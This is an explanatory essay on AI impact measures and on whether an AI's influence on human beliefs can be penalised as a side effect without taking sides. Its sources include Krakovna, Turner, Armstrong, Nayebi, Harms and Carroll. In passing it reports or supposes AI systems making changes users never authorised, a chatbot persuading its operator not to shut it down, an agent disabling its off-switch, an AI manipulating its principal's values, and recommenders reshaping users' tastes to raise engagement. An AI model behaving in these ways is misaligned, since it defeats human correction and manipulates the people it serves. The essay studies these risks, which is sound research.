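# Can an AI's influence on human beliefs be measured as a side effect without taking sides?

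## What does it mean to treat a change in belief as a side effect?

An AI system that works towards a goal changes other things along the way. AI safety researchers call such a change a side effect if the system's stated objective neither requires nor forbids it. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Because the reward depends only on moving the box, it implicitly gives the vase no value, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that saves even a little time.

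Taking away reward for broken vases solves the problem only for vases. The agent could still gouge the walls or short out the electrical sockets, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance.

Today's AI agents, language models that operate software on a user's behalf, also cause side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent finishes its job but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in office work. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and in 15.2% of runs the model made a change that the user had not authorised. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included such a change. Much of this comes from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's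 "Q3 Plan" email, two emails fit the description, and the agent sends one of them without asking. When the ambiguous tasks are excluded, the figure for successful runs drops to 4.1%.

### Penalising change in general

Designers who cannot list everything an AI should leave alone can instead try to penalise change itself. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an AI changes the world. The designer multiplies this score by a weight and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the weight with a vase and an omelette. A robot can avoid breaking a vase by taking a few extra seconds to walk around it, so a moderate penalty is enough to protect the vase. The robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, but the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the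 penalty. If the weight is set well, the robot acts correctly in both cases without a specific rule for vases or eggs.

To score a change, the designer also needs a baseline to compare the world with. One option is the state of the world when the agent starts work, but then the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Under this baseline, the agent takes the dish off the belt because the customer would change the world permanently by eating it.

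A natural alternative is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer now gets the sushi, but the agent can behave badly in another way. In another toy world, a vase is about to fall off a belt and the agent earns reward for rescuing it. The agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, since it would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They propose comparing the world, at every step, with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and projecting both futures forward so that delayed effects count. Combined with a suitable way of measuring the difference, this removes both kinds of bad behaviour in their toy worlds, though they don't claim to have found every kind.

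### Value-free, neutral and value-laden

Although people mind only bad change, designers penalise change in general, mostly as insurance against failing to teach an AI what people value. If they could teach this reliably, the AI would leave the vase alone because its owner likes it, and they would need no separate penalty. A measure that relies on the AI's learned picture of human values fails when that picture is wrong, which is exactly when people need the measure. Alex Turner, who worked out one of the main impact measures, therefore once required that such a measure be "value-agnostic". He has since withdrawn his support for the checklist that contained this requirement, and researchers dispute whether any measure can meet it.

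Some also hope that change in general is a simpler idea than bad change. The entry *low impact* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, suggests that an AI might learn "have fewer side effects" from a manageable amount of training, whereas "avoid bad effects" is as complicated as human values. A penalty on all change is like a library of every possible book of a given length. One sentence describes the whole library, but describing one particular book requires its full text.

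Such a penalty must still meet a high standard. *Safe impact measure* (Yudkowsky, 2015) requires it to register every change that a human might care about, without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls a category value-laden if nobody could apply it reliably without detailed knowledge of what humans care about. His example is an AI with the task of curing cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone would probably matter very little, but most people would call a 5% rise in serotonin important if it markedly changed the patient's emotional state. The AI could not work out which rise matters from biochemistry alone. It might predict the change of mood perfectly and still have no reason to classify it as important, because that depends on what people want for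 themselves. The word "poison" is similar, because two people can agree on everything that vodka does to a liver and disagree on whether the word applies.

Ian Carter, a political philosopher who has long studied whether freedom can be measured, distinguishes value-free concepts from neutral ones in an interview with Costella (2021), *Grounding Equal Freedom*. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethically evaluative term, such as "good", "harmful" or "important". It is neutral if it does not imply that one of a given set of ethical positions is better than the others. A concept is either value-free or not, but its neutrality is always relative to a set of positions and comes in degrees, depending on how large that set is.

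A measure can be value-free without being neutral, or the reverse. A designer could count the users who give up their religion after talking to a chatbot, and reduce the chatbot's reward for each one. This measure is value-free because it is only a headcount. But it penalises the chatbot when users leave a religion and not when they join one, which suits the believer and not the atheist. The designer could instead penalise conversations that harm the user's health. "Harm" is an evaluative word, so this measure is not value-free, but a believer and an atheist could both accept it, which makes it neutral between them. A hermit who prizes fasting and sleepless nights of prayer might object, so the measure becomes less neutral when the hermit is included, even though its definition has not changed.

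A definition can be value-free even if people choose it for ethical reasons. Carter's measure of freedom is based on the physical extent of the actions open to a person, regardless of how worthwhile those actions are. He grants that there can be ethical reasons for measuring freedom this way, but the definition is still value-free because that depends only on the terms it contains. By the same reasoning, an impact measure can be value-free even if people want it in order to protect others from harm.

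People who ask for a measure without values may want different things. Turner and Yudkowsky wanted a measure that an AI could apply without understanding human values. A company whose chatbot serves both believers and atheists might accept a measure that is neutral between them, even if it uses words like "harm" throughout.

### From vases to beliefs

Most of this work concerned physical things. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extended it to epistemic side effects, which are side effects on what someone knows or believes. They require knowledge to be true, so you can lose knowledge while nothing in your head changes. If someone eats the cake in your fridge while you are out, you still believe the cake is there, but you no longer know it, because the belief is now false.

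Read strictly, the term "side effect" covers a very wide range of belief changes. The reward functions researchers use most often depend on the state of the environment, not on anyone's beliefs, so any change in belief caused by an agent with such a reward function is a side effect. The same is arguably true of a chatbot trained to get high user ratings, since its objective covers the ratings and not what users come to believe.

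Klassen and colleagues sort the problem cases by the resulting state of mind. An AI can produce false beliefs by stating a falsehood, by doing something from which onlookers draw the wrong conclusion, or by changing the world without people noticing, so that their beliefs become outdated, as with the cake. It can also produce ignorance. For example, a robot that tidies a room may put things where their owner doesn't know to look. In a talk also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) adds the case of someone who changes your password, locking you out of your account.

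True beliefs can do harm as well. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, Bob falsely believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to go there if it were open. In fact, the mall is open and there is a pandemic. His virtual assistant correctly tells him that the mall is open, so he goes and catches the disease. His first false belief had kept him away from the mall, and the assistant corrected only that one. Klassen and colleagues also mention a surprise birthday party, which can be ruined by telling the truth to the wrong person.

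Their own remedy is to judge a change of belief by how well the person can pursue their goals afterwards. They tried this out in a simulated kitchen and present it as a partial answer. They still list how to represent human beliefs among the open problems.

### Why a belief is harder than a vase

Beliefs can't be observed directly, as a broken vase can, and McIlraith argues that this makes epistemic side effects harder to predict and detect. A designer who wants to penalise them has to estimate what people believe, and the available models of belief are crude. Classical epistemic logic, for instance, assumes that people believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, whereas real people miss inferences, hold conflicting beliefs, and forget.

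Even if a designer could observe a person's beliefs perfectly, they would still have to decide what counts as a large change. Amodei and colleagues noticed this difficulty with physical objects, since a spinning fan can be described as either constant or constantly changing. The problem is worse for beliefs. One man might go from fairly sure to certain that his wife is unfaithful, while another learns the names of fifty rivers. Counting new beliefs would make the second change much larger, even though the first may matter more.

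Treating a change in belief as a side effect is also difficult because changing beliefs is often the whole point. A useful answer shapes what the user believes, and *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) warns that users can take in the content of AI messages and form beliefs that outlast the decision at hand. The problem arises even with a purely physical task. In *low impact*, an AI must paint all cars pink with as little other effect as possible. People will notice that their cars are pink, and whoever gave the order presumably meant them to. But their noticing counts as a change compared with a world in which the AI did nothing, so the AI could lower its impact score by obscuring people's vision. The same scoring would favour a tutor that teaches a lesson, collects its reward and then makes the pupil forget it.

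*Task Success Is Not Enough* gets around this for office agents by listing the changes the user has authorised for each task and using a program to check the agent's actions against that list. The boundary is a convention, offered as a default that others can inspect rather than as the one correct line, but it can at least be written down. It is hard to see what the equivalent list would be for someone who asks a chatbot to explain the history of Palestine. The user has authorised some changes in belief by asking, but the request doesn't specify which ones or how strong they may be.

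Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because a room reflects the preferences of the people who arranged it, and a random disturbance will more often spoil it than improve it. This reason is weaker for beliefs. People do not arrange their beliefs to suit themselves in quite the same way, and someone who asks a question has usually found a gap in what they know. Leaving things as they were is a reasonable default for furniture, but applied to beliefs it preserves the mistaken ones along with the rest.

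People still disagree over which changes in belief are improvements. Klassen and colleagues concede that this is often a matter of perspective, and point out that many parents tell their children about the tooth fairy and see nothing wrong with it. Researchers can make such judgements even when they mean only to measure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* recommends tracking small shifts, such as when a person keeps their stance on a controversial issue but moves a little towards the other side. It describes such a shift as reflecting greater openness or less polarisation, but a campaigner on that issue might call it a loss of resolve.

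Sometimes people worry that a belief has changed too little. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) deals with AI systems that shape the information they give around the user's own hypothesis. Users became more confident in the hypothesis but came no closer to the truth. Their position hardly changed, so an observer has to know the truth to say that something went wrong. This is feasible when an experiment's question has a right answer, but people also talk to chatbots about questions such as abortion and the existence of God, for which nobody has an answer to check against.

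A designer could try to score an AI's influence on belief by its size, by the truth of what people end up believing, or by how useful the new belief is to them. The score could also use the quality of the reasoning that led to the belief, the person's own verdict on the change, or whatever nearly everyone agrees on. Can any of these measures distinguish education from indoctrination without first deciding who is right?

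## Can any measure of impact be free of human values?

Researchers debated whether an impact measure can be free of human values before anyone applied one to beliefs. If nobody can build a value-free measure for physical effects, such as those on vases or the weather, there is little hope of building one for changes in belief, such as religious conversions.

Yudkowsky hoped that "any impact", being the broader category, would be easier to define than "bad impact". *Low impact* describes problems with the obvious definitions. If a designer counts the things that an AI affects, all actions get the same maximum score, because every act affects everything at least slightly. Even the twitch of a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually reach the other side of the galaxy. A penalty based on this count therefore makes no difference to what the AI does.

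Suppose the designer instead measures impact by adding up how far atoms move, compared with a world in which the AI did nothing. Weather is chaotic, so a butterfly flapping its wings can rearrange the atmosphere within a year. An AI that has already disturbed the weather by accident might therefore receive no extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose.

Yudkowsky also sees a way that human values might re-enter the measure. In the pink car example, a designer might let people notice the paint by exempting all consequences of the finished task. But that would also exempt the consequences of pink paint made of self-replicating nanomachines that eat the bystanders. People are happy with the first consequence and not the second, but a measure that relies on this difference loses the simplicity that made "any impact" attractive. He considers allowing only typical consequences instead, since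 nearly every way of painting a car leads people to notice it and very few lead to runaway nanomachines. This works badly for an AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant, because people would want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, whatever the typical amount. He thinks a formula without values would be hard to find but might still exist.

### The yellow lamp and the convection currents

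Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had tried to design formulas for measuring impact, came to think that no purely formal one could work. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he imagines scientists who announce a low-impact AI that can only answer questions. It has four possible outputs. Three turn on lights, one green, one red and one blue. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the scientists can never remember which.

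Suppose an agent cares only about whether a yellow lamp shines in a particular room during a particular hour, and treats a shining lamp as an enormous loss. This agent would count turning on the lamp as a catastrophe and a nuclear war as low-impact. Armstrong agrees that this is a very stupid goal, but it is a possible one, so an AI that had to be low-impact with respect to every possible goal could not turn on the lamp. To allow the lamp and forbid the war, somebody has to rule out the stupid goal, and Armstrong thinks they can only do that by drawing on human values.

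He also gives a less artificial case. An agent might have thoroughly kind aims but care much more about the present than the future. It would find any delay intolerable, and would blame an AI that did nothing in its box for letting thousands of people die in agony.

Physics doesn't provide a standard for low impact, because every action is irreversible by the second law of thermodynamics and its consequences spread outwards at the speed of light. A designer who wants the AI to "keep everything else the same" must therefore decide which features of the world are important and how much change in each of them is small. Armstrong points to a paper that measures low impact by whether the agent preserves vases and avoids irreversible changes. He asks why the paper chooses vases and not the convection currents in the room, which a robot permanently disrupts by crossing the floor, though nobody minds.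 He warns that a model's assumptions can hide this sort of choice. For example, a designer who builds a toy world with a vase but no air has already decided that the vase matters and the air currents don't.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna describes another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People probably don't care if the water is ordinary, but they do if it is special in some way. Krakovna is not sure how much she likes the example, but she thinks a useful measure that ignores human values is probably impossible.

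### Shah's three-way conflict

Krakovna credits this point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who argues that an impact measure will struggle to be objective, safe and useful at once. He calls a measure objective if it doesn't depend on human values, safe if it prevents every catastrophic plan, and useful if the AI can still do things people want. A designer can easily achieve the first two by giving every action except doing nothing a penalty larger than any possible reward, but the measure isn't useful because the AI then does nothing.

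Shah also imagines a world in which people care enormously about being better than machines at board games. There, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, would have been a catastrophe. A measure that took no account of human values would give AlphaGo the same score in that world as in ours, so any limit based on it would have to allow AlphaGo in both or forbid it in both.

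He says he has not proved the claim, and treats it as a challenge that anyone proposing an impact measure should be able to answer. Alex Turner replied that human goals are not like the one in the Go example. People who lose to a Go program can still switch it off and get on with their lives, whereas real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve most of what they want. Turner also warned against concluding that something can't be done just because nobody yet sees how.

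Shah, whose doubts differ from Armstrong's, objected to the yellow-lamp argument because computer scientists often get decent results on problems that no method can solve in every case. He suggested that an AI that had learned sensible concepts would probably not consider the lamp goal reasonable. Armstrong replied that this was his point, because someone still has to define "reasonable".

### Measuring what the AI could do

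Turner's own measure is the main attempt to escape the conflict. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, stopped trying to score changes in the world and scored changes in the agent's abilities. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent its main goal and also a set of auxiliary goals, which serve only as gauges. For each auxiliary goal *i*, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a): how well it could do at that goal if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued the goal as best it could. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the differences without regard to sign:

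Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where R is the original reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty is a share of what the agent could have achieved by waiting.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for crossing a room with a vase in it, and has three auxiliary goals, two involving the vase and one involving reaching the window. If it does nothing, it could score 1.0 and 0.9 on the vase goals and 0.8 on the window goal. If it smashes the vase, both vase scores fall to zero, so the penalty is 1.9 out of a possible 2.7. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the robot's reward drops from 1 to about 0.53. If it walks around the vase and loses 0.05 in total through the delay, it keeps about 0.99, so it does better by avoiding the vase even though nobody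 told it that breaking vases is bad.

Somebody did choose two goals about vases, but Turner and colleagues found that the choice matters less than it might seem. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down. They tested this in small grid worlds where, for example, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner. The auxiliary goals gave each state of the world a random value. Five of these goals were enough, whereas the designers would have needed a huge number to find one resembling "don't have side effects" if abilities were unrelated.

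The penalty also applies when the agent becomes *more* able to achieve things. This matters if, for example, the agent will be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding somewhere in the factory would avoid the shutdown and improve its prospects on every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Even the full penalty has to account for effects beyond the next step to prevent this. A version that compared only the next step failed the off-switch test, because most of the gain from disabling the switch comes later.

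Turner responds to the problem of contrived goals by distinguishing value impact from objective impact. Value impact matters to agents with particular values. He imagines robots on a distant planet who care only about collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turn into worthless obsidian, they suffer a terrible loss that means nothing to a human. An asteroid hitting the Earth has objective impact. It matters to humans and pebble-collectors alike, provided they are on Earth at the time, because death would prevent them from pursuing almost any goal. Turner admits that an agent who thinks every outcome equally good would not care about the asteroid. But he argues that such goals make up a tiny share of all possible goals under any reasonable way of weighting them, so a measure can ignore them.

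Turner's measure handles the yellow lamp fairly well. A random sample of goals will almost never include one that gives overwhelming weight to a single lamp, while a nuclear war would ruin the AI's prospects on nearly all the sampled goals. Armstrong's argument was about a measure that had to work for every possible goal, but Turner's measure only has to work for a sample.

The convection currents are harder to dismiss. The random goals in the experiments were about states of a grid world, and its designers had included crates and vases but no air. The formula is still value-free in Carter's sense, since it contains no evaluative term. But its results depend on how someone chooses to represent the world, and Turner's "reasonable" weighting of goals needs a similar choice.

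*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also lists three practical problems with Turner's method: the agent has to work out how well it could do at every auxiliary goal, nobody has a principled way to set λ, and there is no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. The paper's own method accepts any scoring function and adjusts λ as the agent operates, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But someone has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, a judgment Turner's formula avoided. Turner has said that he is not that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, is also sceptical of this use in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, and proposes using them to check that a system is neutral between different values.

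### The same formula applied to persuasion

Suppose a chatbot persuades a stranger to leave the Methodist church and become a Muslim. This may change how he prays, what he eats and whom he marries, but the chatbot can book a flight or win a game of chess as well as before. For nearly every auxiliary goal, Qᵢ is the same as it would have been if the chatbot had said nothing, so the penalty is close to zero.

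Suppose the chatbot's operator is about to switch it off, and it talks her out of it. It can now pursue every goal, whereas it could have made no further progress on any of them if it had said nothing, so every term in the sum is large. Yet the change in the operator's beliefs may be trivial. Perhaps she misread the calendar, and the chatbot pointed out that the maintenance was due on Thursday. The chatbot would receive the same penalty for this correction as for a lie with the same effect.

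The second verdict is deliberate. Turner and colleagues wanted people to remain able to correct a faulty AI, so it makes sense to penalize the AI for persuading people not to shut it down. But the penalty depends on how a belief affects the AI, not on how it affects the person who holds it. The penalty would start to apply to converting the stranger if converts tended to obey chatbots or ban them.

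A designer could try to fix this by adding auxiliary goals about people, such as "this man is a Methodist" and "this man is a Muslim". The penalty would then reflect the conversion, unless the chatbot was persuasive enough to convert him back at any time. In that case it could still achieve either goal, and the penalty would again be small. So the more power an AI had over someone's beliefs, the less the formula would penalize changing them. The designer would also have to decide which beliefs deserve their own goal, and that is a judgment about what matters. Turner considered a different measure, based on what humans could achieve instead of what the agent could, but set it aside as complicated.

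### Simplified preferences

Despite the yellow lamp example, Armstrong thinks an AI can have a low impact without learning the whole of human morality. He thinks it needs some human preferences, but that simplified ones are enough. People disagree enormously about morality, but much less about what a low-impact AI should do. He says people of every political, moral and cultural persuasion would agree that such an AI should not break vases "needlessly" and can ignore what it does to the air currents in the room. Finding such preferences must be easier than writing down a complete set of human values, since the same simplified set is compatible with many different complete ones.

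A measure built this way would contain some human values, because someone has to put in the preference for vases, but it could still be neutral between most of the people who argue about politics and religion. Krakovna takes a similar view in her AXRP interview, where she suggests that preferences could enter through how a measure represents the world or how it weights different options. She is less sure than Armstrong that learning these preferences is easier than learning human values in general, but she thinks a separate penalty would at least make the AI's goals easier for people to inspect. Armstrong still suspects that the preferences are much harder to get right than everything else, while many of his colleagues think they can be added once the formula is right.

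He cites no survey for his observation that people agree about vases, but it is easy to believe. A Catholic and a communist can both want the robot to walk around the vase because their disagreement has nothing to do with the vase. But they may disagree about a change in belief itself. If the Catholic's neighbour converts to Catholicism, she thinks it is the best thing that could happen to him, and the communist thinks he has been taken in. The AI sides with one of them if it scores the conversion as a gain or a loss, and both will object if it scores the conversion as unimportant, like the convection currents.

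People can also disagree about what is done "needlessly". Everyone can see that the robot doesn't need to break the vase to cross the room. But if a pupil asks a chatbot where humans came from, a biologist will say that a good answer has to leave the pupil believing in evolution. A creationist will say that the chatbot could have explained what biologists think without making the pupil believe it. They disagree about which change in belief the task required, and so about which change was a side effect.

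Most beliefs are not like this. Nobody objects when a traveller learns the time of a train. People who disagree about religion might still agree that an AI should not convert anyone by threats or trickery, and surveys can test how far they agree. But that preference is about the method of persuasion, so the size of the change in belief no longer determines whether the influence is acceptable.

### Is a short list of values enough?

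Some recent work also tries to make AI safe with only a few values. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a mathematical reason to keep the list short. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as an exchange of messages between N agents, some human and some artificial, who must come to roughly agree on M objectives. Even if they are all perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, the number of messages that his method may need grows as

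MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

D is the number of possible states in the largest task, ε is how far apart the agents may remain, and δ is the chance of failure they accept. Real tasks can have an enormous number of states. Nayebi also proves that no cleverer method avoids the problem when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large.

Nayebi's (2025) remedy, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, is to ask for much less. He gives an AI five values in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid closing off options, and do its task well. The fourth value is a version of Turner's penalty. He proves that in a simplified game about an off-switch, an agent with these values always waits for the human and says only true things. If the agent has to learn the values from data, the chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors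 in what it learns. Learning the values accurately is the main remaining difficulty. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further by proposing openness to human correction as the only target. Under this proposal, an AI's actions should, among other things, be easy to reverse and understandable to a person who takes time to think about them.

Nayebi calls openness to correction an "amoral" target in the 2025 version of his paper and "universally neutral" in the version published in February 2026. The newer label fits better, since a list that includes honesty and obedience is hardly amoral. But the target is less clearly neutral when the AI talks to people. The "beliefs" in his version of Turner's penalty are the AI's own estimates of the state of the world, not people's beliefs. His test of truthfulness covers statements about the physical situation and the AI's observations.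 It can score "The switch is on the left", but it can score "God exists" only if the designer has already decided whether to include God in the description of the world. An AI that makes only true statements also gets a perfect score, even if its selection is one-sided.

The off-switch value measures whether the switch would work if someone pressed it, and it still would if the AI talked the operator out of pressing it. Nayebi suggests that the fourth value could also penalise any change in the probability that someone presses the switch, but this would treat an honest warning and a lie alike. His proof that the human benefits overall also assumes what he calls vigilance, meaning that the human always switches the AI off when, given all they have seen and all the AI has told them, they should expect letting it act to turn out worse. Such a person draws the right conclusion from whatever the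 AI chooses to say, so the proof does not cover anyone a skilled persuader could mislead with true statements.

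## Can an AI be kept neutral by limiting its influence, whatever the content?

A designer who cannot say which changes in belief are good could try to limit an AI's influence over all of them. One way is to penalise the AI in proportion to the size of each change. Another is to design the AI's objective so that it gains nothing from what people come to believe. Neither method requires anyone to judge whether a particular belief is true or wise.

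### Penalising the size of the change

Turner's penalty barely registers a religious conversion because it measures what the AI can do. A more direct penalty would compare what a person believes after talking to the AI with what they would have believed under a baseline, for example if the AI had said nothing. If the beliefs are probabilities, a standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

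D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the probability the person gives to possibility *x* after the conversation, and Q(x) is the probability they would have given it under the baseline. The sum is over all possibilities and is measured in nats. It is zero if the two sets of beliefs match and grows as they differ more.

Suppose two people each find a mushroom, and each puts the chance that it is poisonous at 0.2. A chatbot moves both of them to 0.95. The calculation is the same for each:

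0.95 × ln(0.95/0.2) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.8) ≈ 1.34 nats

The first mushroom is a death cap, so the chatbot may have saved a life, but the second is a chanterelle, so it has put someone off a safe meal. The penalty would also be 1.34 nats if the chatbot persuaded a third person that a death cap was safe, lowering her probability that it was poisonous from 0.8 to 0.05.

An accuracy score would separate these cases, but only if someone knew which mushroom was which. The divergence can be calculated without knowing this, so it is attractive for questions on which people disagree. Moving someone's belief in God from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a divergence of 1.76 nats, and so does moving it from 0.9 to 0.1. The formula favours neither direction, unlike a count of users who leave a religion.

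An AI penalized for influencing beliefs might still make beneficial changes to them if the reward were large enough. Krakovna's robot still makes the omelette despite the penalty for breaking eggs, and a chatbot would likewise still answer a question about mushrooms. But if the reward comes from user ratings, the chatbot gets it for any answer the user likes, so the reward would outweigh the penalty for a mistaken warning as easily as for a correct one.

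### Which beliefs, and compared with what?

Whoever calculates the divergence must first decide which possibilities to include. Suppose a chatbot tells you the four-digit code of a bicycle lock. If you thought all 10,000 codes equally likely and are now certain of one, the divergence is ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. Suppose it also lowers your belief in God from 0.9 to 0.5. That is about 0.5 nats, so the lock code counts eighteen times as much as the change in religious belief. The designer can leave out lock codes or give religious beliefs a larger weight, but either choice requires judging that religious beliefs matter more. Nearly everyone would accept that judgment, but they would find it harder to agree on how much weight to give a belief about vaccines compared with a belief about the afterlife.

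The choice of baseline can matter even more. Suppose that, without the chatbot, both people would have looked in a field guide. The guide would have brought the person with the death cap to 0.9, so the chatbot's 0.95 is a change of less than 0.02 nats. It would have brought the person with the chanterelle down to 0.05, so his divergence is about 2.65 nats. The penalty is now large for the bad influence and close to zero for the good one, though the formula contains nothing about truth.

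This works only because the field guide is accurate. If the first person would otherwise have asked a friend who was sure the mushroom was edible, and the friend would have lowered her probability that it was poisonous to 0.05, the chatbot would be penalized 2.65 nats for a warning that saved her life. A designer who uses this baseline relies on the accuracy of the friends, newspapers and search engines that each user would otherwise have consulted.

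The designer could instead compare the person's beliefs with what they were before the conversation. The AI would then be penalized for changes that other people caused, as the agent in the sushi restaurant was, and could lower its penalty by hiding the morning paper from the person. Keeping beliefs as they were is also dangerous when the world changes. For example, if a flood washes away a bridge overnight, a driver who still believes the bridge is there may drive into the river.

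Penalising an AI for every change of mind it causes also favours whatever most people already think. In a society where most people accept slavery, the penalty would mostly protect slavery, even though it would be the same for converting one slave owner as for converting one abolitionist. It therefore favours people who are content with the present spread of opinion over people who want to change it.

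### Harms's stopgap

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, ran into this problem in 2024 while trying to write a formula for corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction by the person in charge of it. He calls that person the principal. His formula multiplies two numbers:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

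Empowerment is how much more power the principal has to shape the world through their own actions than they would if the AI did nothing. Empowerment alone would allow the AI to rewrite the principal's values whenever doing so made the principal more powerful. Harms therefore added the second number, which compares the values the principal is likely to have under the AI's influence with those they would have had if the AI had done nothing. This number is 1 if the two sets of values match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap at all.

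Harms wanted to penalise only bad changes in values, but he did not know how to define them, so as a stopgap he penalised all changes. He called this a bad choice because it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. He also thought it might lead the AI to brainwash its principal into unlearning whatever they had learned because of it. A reader pointed out that such an AI could not protect its principal from manipulation by other people, since that manipulation would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Harms agreed, and added that the AI might even manipulate the principal on those people's behalf. He has since warned that the whole formula is critically flawed because of a separate problem with how it measures power.

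He suggested comparing the principal's values only with what they would be if the AI froze for the current minute. The AI could then build a fortress against outside manipulators when asked, because the principal's values would hardly change in any one minute. But if the baseline restarts every minute, slow persuasion incurs little penalty. Under the divergence measure from the mushroom example, a single jump from 0.2 to 0.95 incurs a penalty of 1.34 nats. Three equal steps, each measured from the last, total 0.49 nats, and five total 0.30. With enough steps, the total gets arbitrarily close to zero.

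Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it works like a human brain, thought that Harms had understated how bad the stopgap was. Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that even a plain true fact can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant to protect only what people want for its own sake. His AI could change his plan to go to the store by telling him that it was closed, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated the problem, though he still had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

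The distinction between teaching someone a fact and changing his values helps in the store example but may not be neutral in the pig example. An animal rights campaigner could say that the listener already cared about suffering and that the stories taught him a fact about where it happens. A pig farmer could say that the stories gave the same man a new value. The AI has to side with one of them before it can calculate its penalty. Religious conversion is difficult for the same reason, since a convert may learn what she considers a fact about God and want different things as a result.

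Someone also has to choose whose beliefs and values count. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* includes short stories for training a corrigible AI, each labeled by whether the AI behaves as it should. In one, the principal orders a pamphlet claiming the Holocaust is a fiction. The AI refuses and offers accurate history instead, which is labeled a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. An AI that obeyed would leave its principal's opinions alone, but the pamphlet might change its readers' minds. A penalty that covers only the principal would not count those changes.

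### What would people have come to like anyway?

A recommender system, the software that chooses what appears in a feed of videos or articles, can't stay silent as a chatbot can, because it has to show something. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) therefore had to decide what to compare its influence with.

Carroll and colleagues worried that a recommender trained to keep people engaged over a long period would gain by changing their tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. They listed a few changes that they trusted not to be especially harmful and treated large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. The crudest was no change at all. Another was the "natural" shift, which is how a person's tastes would develop if they could see everything on offer and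 had full control over how their preferences changed. Since no such person exists, they substituted someone whose recommender picks items at random.

The system measures the distance between two sets of tastes using the items a person chooses. If *x* describes an item and *u* describes a person's tastes, the item's value to that person is the product uᵀx. The system adds up the value of the chosen items under the person's current tastes, then subtracts their value under the tastes the person would have had after the trusted shift. A large difference means that the person enjoys the chosen items but would not have enjoyed them after the trusted shift.

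Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, since nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all of them started near 130 degrees. Two regions of the circle made users more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged. The penalised recommender was trained on the sum of three scores with equal weight: the value of its choices to users as they now were, as they had been at the start, and as they would have become with random recommendations. The results, averaged over 1,000 runs, were:

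| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Seeks long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Seeks long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one region of the circle. With their original tastes, users would have got nothing from what they now chose. The penalty kept them much closer to those original tastes, with some loss of engagement. The method still worked when the recommender had no access to users' true preferences and learned from a model of users built from records of their past choices.

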